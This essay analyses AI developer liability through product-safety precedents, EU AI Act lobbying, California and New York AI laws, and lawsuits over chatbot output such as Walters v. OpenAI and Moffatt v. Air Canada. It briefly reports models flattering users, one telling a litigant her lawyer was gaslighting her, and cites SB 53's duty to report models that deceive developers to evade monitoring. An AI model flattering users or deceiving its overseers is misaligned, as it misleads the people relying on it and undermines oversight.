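Amazon (2025) sued to overturn the CPSC's orders, complaining that the agency had pursued one company instead of making a general rule and that its own acting chairman had admitted the statute was "not perfectly clear" on the point. The timing seemed to help Amazon, because the Supreme Court had recently ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws (Foley & Lardner, *The CPSC and Amazon*). A federal court in Maryland nevertheless ruled for the CPSC on 24 November 2026 and dismissed the lawsuit. Amazon told Dow Jones it was reviewing its options, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

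Control over prices hurt Uber's case most. Independent sellers on Amazon set their own prices, which makes Amazon more like Airbnb in this respect, but it still lost over recalls. What a company has to control depends on the duty in dispute. Control over prices matters a lot in deciding whether drivers are in business for themselves, but much less in deciding who must get 400,000 dangerous products out of people's homes. Amazon handled the deliveries and returns of those products.

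### Where the control test fits AI developers

The test is easiest to apply to a chatbot that its developer runs. Tarn, the fictional developer, sets the price of Tarn Chat, decides who may use it and can close accounts. Tarn's own model writes every answer, so there is no independent supplier to connect users with. Tarn therefore shapes the service more than Uber did, because Uber's drivers could turn down trips.

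The pharmacy chain's medicines assistant is harder to classify. Tarn charges for access to the model, but the pharmacy decides what the assistant is for, which leaflets it consults and what customers pay, and could switch to another developer's model. On those facts Tarn looks like Airbnb. But the comparison fails on one important point, because Tarn trained the model that recommends the dose, whereas Airbnb did not build the flats.

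Tarn also differs from Uber in what it knows. Uber priced and tracked every ride, while Tarn may not know that a customer is using its model to work out doses, and did not direct the customer to do so. California's employment test suggests that this might not help Tarn much, because the test counts control that a company has the right to exercise, even if it never does. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can monitor a customer's use or cut it off. One that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download gives up most of that power, so the case for treating it like Uber is weaker.

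Alignment failures fit the control test badly. Uber could tell a driver to open the door for a passenger and could dismiss a driver who refused. Tarn chose how to train its model, but it did not choose the harmful habit the model picked up and may not know how to remove it. If control means the ability to prevent a particular act, Tarn had little. The reasoning in *Bolger* would be worse for Tarn, because it depended on Amazon's place in the supply chain, not on whether Amazon could have prevented the battery fault.

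A developer that filters and monitors more also has more control, so safety measures could count against it, as moderation did against Prodigy. Uber argued in *Aslam* that some of its controls existed only to satisfy the licensing rules for minicabs, and the UK Supreme Court refused to give them less weight for that reason. But *Aslam* was a claim about wages, and a court deciding whether a developer had been careless could treat its filters as evidence of care.

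## 2021–2024: The fight over regulating models or their uses

Courts had to fit Uber and Amazon into decades-old categories, but the European Union set out to write new ones for AI, so developers could argue over the labels before they became law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, classifying AI systems by use. A system for screening job applicants was high-risk, while a spam filter was not. A language model that could do either job had no obvious place in the scheme.

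The Commission deliberately left general-purpose AI undefined. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes minutes in which the Commission explained that it needed no definition "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and obtained many of the relevant documents through freedom of information requests.

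If a recruitment firm had built a CV-screening tool using a model from Tarn, the fictional developer, the 2021 proposal would have required the firm to meet every duty for high-risk systems, from checking the training data to arranging human oversight. Tarn would have had none of these duties unless it had adapted the model for that use itself.

### The Council's drafts and the exclusion clause

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, reopened the question. A different country chairs it every six months, and three of them wrote drafts. In November 2021 Slovenia introduced the term "general purpose AI system", but only to confirm that the Act would apply to such a system once someone gave it a purpose the Act covered, and not before. France reversed this in June 2022 by applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems themselves, though developers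 would check their own compliance.

The Czech presidency kept the duties but postponed them. Its September draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), left the Commission to decide later how the requirements should apply, after assessing their likely effects. The final version, which governments adopted on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, gave the Commission 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do this. Because a general-purpose system has no single intended purpose, the final version also said developers would have to treat its possible high-risk uses as if they had intended them.

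The same version exempted a developer from all of these duties if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in its instructions or accompanying information. The Council of the EU required the developer to make the exclusion in good faith, and treated it as invalid if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A developer that learned of actual misuse also had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

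Tarn could therefore have escaped the requirements with a sentence in its manual ruling out recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses, provided it had no good reason to expect customers to ignore it. The exclusion would have made inapplicable the article that required Tarn to give other businesses the information they needed for their own compliance. A recruitment firm that used the model anyway would have had to meet all the high-risk duties, with no right under the Act to Tarn's help.

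### The developers' case

Google and Microsoft wanted no duties on general-purpose systems. In a July 2022 paper to the Commission, which Schyns quotes, Google argued that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the rules on data, transparency and human oversight would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI, because nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements "without knowing the purpose of a general purpose tool".

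Microsoft's point about purpose is a good one. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its task, to use data that suits the people it affects, and to let a person step in. Tarn cannot know whether its model screens CVs accurately enough until it knows which jobs are on offer, who is applying and what recruiters do with the results. The recruitment firm knows all of this. It also decides whether to use the model for screening or only to write rejection letters, and the risk depends heavily on that choice.

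BSA (2022), a software industry group that Microsoft created in 1988, led ten trade associations in asking the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that most of its uses are low-risk, so duties on every general-purpose system would burden much harmless work. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, warned that developers might stop supplying Europe with systems for high-risk uses. The US government made similar objections in an unofficial paper to the Czech presidency.

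In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper setting out its position. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its language model of the time, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. In a footnote, it described itself as operating "primarily as a general purpose system provider" and suggested that the Act's conformity checks might therefore not apply to it.

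OpenAI backed the claim by describing its safeguards. Customers reached GPT-3 through a programming interface, which let the company review who signed up, monitor what they built and cut off repeat abusers. It gave extra scrutiny to applications in fields such as law, medicine and finance. It would not support using GPT-3 to decide whether someone was eligible for a job, but might support using it to suggest wording for a job advertisement that a person then reviewed.

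These safeguards are a reason to trust OpenAI more, but they weaken the argument that only the customer knows how the model is used. OpenAI knew enough about its customers' uses to tell an acceptable recruitment tool from an unacceptable one. The argument is stronger for a developer that publishes its model's weights and never learns who downloaded them.

OpenAI expected to qualify for the exclusion clause, which was already in the French draft, but objected to its condition on misuse. A developer that studied how people might misuse its system would acquire the "sufficient reasons" that disqualified it from the exemption, while one that never looked would remain exempt. Prodigy had faced much the same problem when it moderated its boards. OpenAI proposed exempting developers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against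 it. This rule was better than the Council's because it rewarded developers for looking for problems, but it still exempted them from the high-risk requirements.

Bitkom (2022), a German industry association, wanted a weaker condition, under which a developer would lose the exemption only if it promoted the system for high-risk uses. A developer could then have kept the exemption even if it knew that customers were ignoring its instructions.

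*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), the TIME article that made the white paper public, quotes Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights as saying of the company, "They got what they asked for." The European Parliament had dropped a proposal to class AI that produces human-seeming text as high-risk, as OpenAI had asked. But Google, Microsoft and the US government had also opposed treating general systems as high-risk, so OpenAI's own influence is hard to isolate. In December, the Council kept the misuse condition, although OpenAI had asked it three months earlier to remove the condition.

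### The case for duties on the developer

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, led the best-known reply. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that some faults are in the model before anyone chooses a use for it. A model may have memorised phone numbers and medical documents from its training data, or learned to produce hate speech about minorities. A business that builds on the model inherits these faults and usually cannot remove them, because it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, as the developer can.

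If the fault is in the model, regulating only uses also means every customer has to find it separately. A hundred recruitment firms would each test Tarn's model for the same bias and could at best filter the results, whereas Tarn could correct the model once for all of them. Gebru and colleagues also argue that if the law places every duty on the business closest to the public, the developer profits from uses it takes no responsibility for and has less reason to spend money on testing.

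AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, which lists more than 50 individuals and institutions as supporters, objected strongly to the exclusion clause. It compared the clause to privacy notices, which companies publish and hardly anyone reads, and warned that a line in the technical documentation would let the largest companies escape responsibility. It also argued that customers should answer for the context in which they used the model.

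Some smaller European firms had reached the same view for commercial reasons. Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign the BSA letter. The alliance advised them against it. Smaller firms mostly build on other companies' models, so exempting the developers would have left them with the compliance work. Not all small firms agreed. Allied for Startups signed the letter and argued that many European start-ups were developing general-purpose systems themselves. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta, which makes it a less convincing voice for small companies, although the start-ups it described did exist.

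The two sides were partly arguing about different faults. The recruitment firm has to test whether a CV tool is fair to older applicants, because that depends on the job, the applicants and the recruiter, but the developer can test whether the model reveals people's medical records before it has any customers. Gebru and colleagues concede that researchers had no settled way to evaluate general models and that nobody could ensure that one works for every possible use. This supports Microsoft's objection to applying all the high-risk requirements to a model, but it does not justify exempting the developer from testing for the faults it can find or from telling its customers what it knows.

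Under this division, most alignment failures are the developer's responsibility. If training has made Tarn's model prone to flattery, the problem may appear in a medicines assistant, a tutoring app and a companion chatbot, though the businesses running them did not cause it. Each business sees only its own users, so it may not recognise the flattery as a fault in the model.

### From foundation models to two tiers

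ChatGPT's popularity made it harder to put off deciding how to regulate general models. In March 2023 the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the Act proposed classifying AI that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

In June 2023, Parliament settled on a separate category for "foundation models", a term it borrowed from Stanford University researchers, who used it for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), developers of these models would have to show how they dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that a machine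 had produced it and summarise the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would apply however customers used the model, but they were lighter than those for high-risk systems. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category.

About 150 European companies complained in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission, the European Council* and the Parliament that the AI Act would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, a new French developer of language models, helped initiate the letter. European industry now had its own developers to protect, and the French government, whose 2022 draft had first imposed duties on general systems, turned against Parliament's version.

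The American companies changed their requests as the negotiations progressed. In September 2023 Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. When negotiators began discussing an upper tier for very capable models, Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only that tier. Google wanted to reject the tier, and compared it to regulating the details of how a car is built instead of crash-testing the finished car. The comparison helps Google less than it seems to, because a carmaker can change a weak part after a failed crash test, whereas a business that rents access to a model usually has to ask the developer to change it.

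In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish documents describing their models' abilities and limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking a code. Like Google and Microsoft in 2022, the governments argued that the risk came from the application and not from the technology.

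Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the resistance largely to lobbying. It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. The figures are good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence that lobbying changed the governments' minds. France and Germany also wanted their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, to compete with American companies, and might have resisted the rules even without Google's lobbying.

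Negotiators agreed on a compromise on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It has two tiers:

- Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of this.
- Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

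The Act regulates models whatever their use, so the developers lost their main argument. But they avoided the high-risk label, and most of them have to do paperwork rather than safety testing. The 2022 exclusion clause did not survive as an exemption from the model duties, although developers and regulators still dispute whether a disclaimer can keep a system out of the high-risk category. OpenAI has adapted to the new label. *EU AI Act*, a guidance page for its customers, refers to "our general-purpose AI models" and acknowledges the company's obligation to publish summaries of their training content.

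### California and New York

The same argument began in California in February 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They would also have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

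Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, objected that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who led the creation of an influential image dataset, wrote in *Fortune* that no developer could predict every use of its model. She expected the threat of liability to make companies stop releasing open models, which universities and small firms depend on.

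Ng's comparison works for ordinary products but less well for the catastrophes in the bill. A person who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will not comply with rules on weapon-making applications, and the developer may be the only law-abiding company able to prevent this misuse. The comparison also overlooks faults in the motor, which the blender company cannot repair. Li's concern about open models was stronger. Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the developer would still have had to consider what others might do with copies they had downloaded.

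The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He criticised it for applying strict standards to large models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, an argument developers had also made in Brussels. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. This second objection suggests that the bill used the wrong test to decide which models to cover, and does not support regulating uses alone.

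Newsom appointed Li and other experts to advise on a replacement. In a June 2025 report, they recommended more transparency from developers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener built both into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

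| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models passed the cost and computing thresholds | Those training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care against catastrophes, follow a safety plan, undergo audits | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | Much the same as SB 53 |
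| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Computing thresholds give a company little room to choose its category, because calling a model a tool does not change how many operations the developer used. Uber, by contrast, could call itself a technology company. The thresholds are still a crude measure of danger, as Newsom's point about smaller models implies.

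SB 53 also covers some alignment failures directly. Developers must report when a model deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This duty applies regardless of what a customer was using the model for, and it would have been hard to assign to anyone under a law that regulated only applications.

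Both state laws impose much weaker consequences after harm than SB 1047 would have. They rely on fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, and neither gives injured users a right to sue. Those users still have to bring claims under ordinary liability law, where the developer can dispute whether its model is a product.

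## 2023–2026: The claim that AI is only a tool

People who sue over a chatbot's answer have to show that its developer is responsible for the words. Developers often reply that they only supply a tool, and that whoever uses it is responsible for the resulting words, advice or decisions. This is plainly right for some software, such as a word processor used to write a libellous letter. From 2023 the claim came up in disputes over defamation, song lyrics, legal advice, air fares and hiring. Developers did best when the user had known the output was wrong, and worst when the software itself had supplied the harmful part.

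### Section 230 and AI output

Section 230 does not cover text that a service helped to create, so its coverage of a chatbot's answers depends on whether the developer helps to create them.

*Gonzalez v. Google*, argued before the US Supreme Court in February 2023, concerned YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. During the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, according to GZERO Media. He reasoned that a program that writes poems or polemics does more than pick out or digest what others have written. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case in May without interpreting Section 230.

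The two legislators who wrote the statute took the same view. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, agreed in Reason that the company behind a chatbot would have no immunity. Ron Wyden, a Democrat who is now a senator, said in 2023 that the section protects companies that host users' speech and has nothing to do with companies' own products. Courts give little weight to what legislators say decades later, but the words "in whole or in part" in the definition of a content provider support their reading.

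The contrary argument is that a model only recombines other people's text at a user's request, or "remixes" its training data, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal describes it. Daily Journal answers that this argument should fail if the false statement did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out in *Large Libel Models?* that all human speech also rearranges words the speaker has met before. If rearranging words were enough for immunity, a newspaper would not count as the author of its own articles.

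The remix argument is stronger when a chatbot faithfully summarises a defamatory article than when it confuses an honest company with a fraudulent one. The first case resembles Judge Kozinski's example of an editor who only corrects spelling, while the second is closer to his example of an editor who cuts the word "not".

A trial court came close to the question in March 2026. Swindlers had used Facebook advertisements to lure people into buying Chinese penny stocks, and the victims in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that Meta's software had written part of the advertisements. The swindlers typed in a message, and Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool produced versions with new text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the swindlers had inspired the language but that it was "still the creation of Meta", according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to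 Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he applied Section 230 to a very similar fraud because those victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

The *Bouck* victims gained little from their victory. In June Seeborg dismissed their case under a federal law that bars many state-law claims about false statements in securities sales. The law applied because they had argued that Meta helped to write the lies.

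Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call the March ruling unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit. It is weak authority on chatbots, because Seeborg was deciding only whether the allegations would be enough if true, and the tool reworked advertisements instead of answering questions. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, contrasts the ruling with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same district court held that a site kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. Under these rulings, immunity depends on what the AI did with the text.

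An answer from a higher court may take years. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in a case California brought against Meta, that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they can appeal. Many defendants will presumably settle before then.

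Chatbot developers have also been slow to ask for immunity under Section 230. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had not raised this defence in a suit over one of them, and took this as a sign that companies doubted it would work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) found that the defence had not been raised in any of the suits that families of teenagers had brought by that October. Character.AI argued instead that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. This argument is hard to reconcile with the tool claim, because a company that calls the output protected speech has to explain whose speech it is. One possible answer, from Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, is that users have their own right to receive information.

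### False statements about people

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then opened a new conversation and gave it only a web address. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but produced a summary anyway. It wrongly stated that the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's, and accusing him of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

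In OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the company called ChatGPT a "software program" but relied on ordinary defamation law. Section 230 does not appear among the statutes it cited. It even told the court that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog". Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds:

- The output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact (Covington (2025)). OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Riehl admitted that he had not believed the summary, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes.
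- OpenAI was not at fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. According to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, he could not show even negligence, because the company worked hard to reduce such errors and warned users about the rest.
- Walters could recover no damages. He had testified that the exchange did not harm him, and he had never asked for a correction.

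The first ground depends heavily on Riehl, who had the real complaint and had already read a press release about it. Someone who knew nothing of the lawsuit would have had more reason to believe the summary. The ground of fault could protect developers in more cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reads the ruling as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucinations, or confident false answers, can never have acted with actual malice. Cason also refused to hold a developer automatically liable for every hallucination. She did not need to find that the words were Riehl's, so OpenAI's victory is weak evidence for or against the claim that AI is only a tool.

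Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The summary wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River said that customers had cancelled contracts because they believed it. The company is less clearly a public figure than a radio host, so it may not have to prove actual malice.

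Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled that August, and he agreed to advise it on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google over other false accusations, including one of sexual assault. Google replied that hallucinations are a well-known problem and that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into a misleading answer. This defence is fair when someone sets out to extract a falsehood, because that person has contributed a good deal to it, but not when a user asked an innocent question. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on whether the company is the speaker.

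In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich in Germany issued a temporary injunction against Google because an AI Overview had falsely linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the overview had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own content, whereas a search engine that only lists pages can say that other people wrote them.

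### Who answers for copied song lyrics

In a copyright case, also in Munich, OpenAI argued more directly that users are responsible for output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued it over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced when users asked for them. OpenAI replied that its models do not store copies of the texts they learn from, and that the user causes each output by writing a prompt.

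The Munich court rejected both arguments in November 2025. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the company ran the models, had chosen the training data and was responsible for the memorisation, while the users had contributed only simple requests. The ruling was open to appeal.

The ruling's scope depends partly on how simple the requests were. A user who pasted in most of a song and got the model to finish it would have determined much more of the output. But for an ordinary request, the court's reasoning is close to *Roommates.com*. The lyrics were the infringing part, and they came from OpenAI's model. It did not matter that OpenAI had never wanted its models to memorise songs.

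### Legal advice in Illinois

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her the settlement was final. According to Nippon's complaint, she uploaded the lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered yes. She dismissed the lawyer, used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, and lost. She then brought a second lawsuit, in which she filed 44 motions and related documents, one of which cited a case that does not exist (Zeller, in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*).

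In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI, seeking the $300,000 Nippon had spent responding and $10 million in punitive damages. It accused OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement contract and abusing the legal process. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes Nippon's allegation that ChatGPT was "aware of the settlement agreement".

OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in May. According to Mealey's summary in *OpenAI* (2026), the company argues that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs and is not a person. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT therefore cannot practise law, encourage anyone, or have the knowledge required for a claim of interfering with a contract.

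This is a good reply to the allegation that ChatGPT was "aware" of something. It is a weaker defence for OpenAI, which is the defendant and a legal person. A carmaker sued over faulty brakes would not be helped by the fact that a car is not a legal person. OpenAI's argument about causation is better, because Dela Torre decided to file each document and the judges in her cases had the power to stop her. The motion was still undecided when Zeller, the general counsel of a security company, wrote about it.

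If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT told an angry client what she hoped to hear, although asking a question is not a request for flattery. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was in the design, and that neither accuracy nor disclaimers would have fixed it. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI did not prohibit users from relying on ChatGPT for legal advice until October 2025, after these events. An earlier prohibition would have strengthened OpenAI's case against Dela Torre, but Nippon never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

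### Air Canada's chatbot

Businesses that use chatbots to serve customers have tried a different argument. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The same answer linked to a page that said the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

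Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded the customer about C$650 plus interest and fees.

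The decision binds no other court, and Rivers did not have to consider who had built the chatbot or how it worked. His point about checking is still useful because developers rely heavily on warnings telling users to verify what they read. Air Canada and OpenAI would both have avoided liability under their own descriptions of their chatbots. Air Canada treated its chatbot as too independent for the airline to be responsible for it, and OpenAI described ChatGPT as too passive to do anything wrong.

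### Workday and the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the federal laws he relied on did not cover software vendors like itself.

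The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, let much of Mobley's case against Workday proceed. Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. But the laws also cover "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. Workday's marketing counted against it, as Prodigy's and Uber's had. Its website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

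Lin tested the vendor argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were only a toolmaker, it seemed nobody would be liable.

Agency law creates a difficulty for Mobley, because an agent normally works under someone else's control and employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers keep enough control because they can switch features off, override the results or end the contract. Chang would distinguish an agent from a toolmaker by how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. If recruiters are free to ignore a recommendation but almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision. The test is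 sensible, but it requires evidence of what recruiters actually did, which differs between employers.

Workday is now contesting that evidence. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over forty to join a preliminary collective claim, and more than 15,000 did. According to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026), on 22 June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's objections to Mobley's amended claims. Workday has told the press that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). On 10 November it asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of people.

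According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections. The lack of evidence of scoring is a more serious problem for the claimants. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday was in fact an agent.

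### When a tool's user alone should answer

Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer decided whom to exclude and the program only carried out that decision. The table compares the features that make this outcome fair with those of a chatbot.

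| What must be true | The spreadsheet | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the part that does the harm. | Yes. The employer sets the age limit. | Sometimes. A fraudster asks for a scam letter, but Riehl did not ask for an accusation against Walters. |
| The result follows predictably from the instruction. | Yes. | Often not. Riehl got a true summary and a false one of the same lawsuit on the same day. |
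| The user can realistically check the result before it does harm. | Yes. The employer can read the list. | It depends on what the user knows or has to hand. |
| The maker no longer controls the tool. | Yes, if it runs on the employer's computer. | No, if the developer runs the model. Largely yes, if users download its weights. |

Developers mostly rely on users being able to check answers, and on warnings that tell them to. In Riehl's case this worked because he had the original document. Many people use a chatbot because they lack the original or could not judge it. A patient who asks Tarn Chat about a blood thinner would need a pharmacist to check the answer, and could have asked the pharmacist instead. Warnings also don't protect the people an answer is about, such as Wolf River or the Munich publishers, who may never have used the product.

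OpenAI's expert witness in *Walters* wrote that developers cannot feasibly check the accuracy of answers as a model produces them. That is a reason not to blame a developer for each false sentence. But a developer, unlike its users, can change how often its model invents facts or flatters people, so it makes sense to judge the developer on its training, testing and warnings. Cason did roughly this when she considered whether OpenAI had been negligent.

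The claim that AI is only a tool is strongest when a user deliberately seeks the harmful output or runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Chang accepts that a developer that only publishes a model's weights does not become the agent of an employer that uses them. In less clear cases, the developer and the user may both be responsible. An employer that relies on a biased ranking can be liable for discrimination even if Workday is also liable.

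Calling software a tool also leaves open who was using it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that, under federal hacking law, a person, not an AI agent, gains access to a computer. Techdirt points out that it is harder to determine which person did so.

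## 2021–2026: Product or service in the American courts

Besides claiming that AI is only a tool, developers sued over deaths and injuries can argue that a chatbot is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply. If a court agrees, an injured user or a bereaved family cannot rely on strict liability and has to prove that the company was careless.

The product label helps claimants more in some states than in others. In California, a claimant can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Putting that burden on the company helps claimants against an AI developer, which holds nearly all the records of how it trained and tested its model. Many other states require the claimant to identify a safer design that the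 company could reasonably have used, which comes close to proving carelessness.

### Why ideas are not products

American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted the Third Restatement of Torts, which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Under the Restatement, other things, such as electricity, count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count, even when a business sells them. A chatbot is intangible, so a claimant has to argue that it is distributed and used in a similar enough way.

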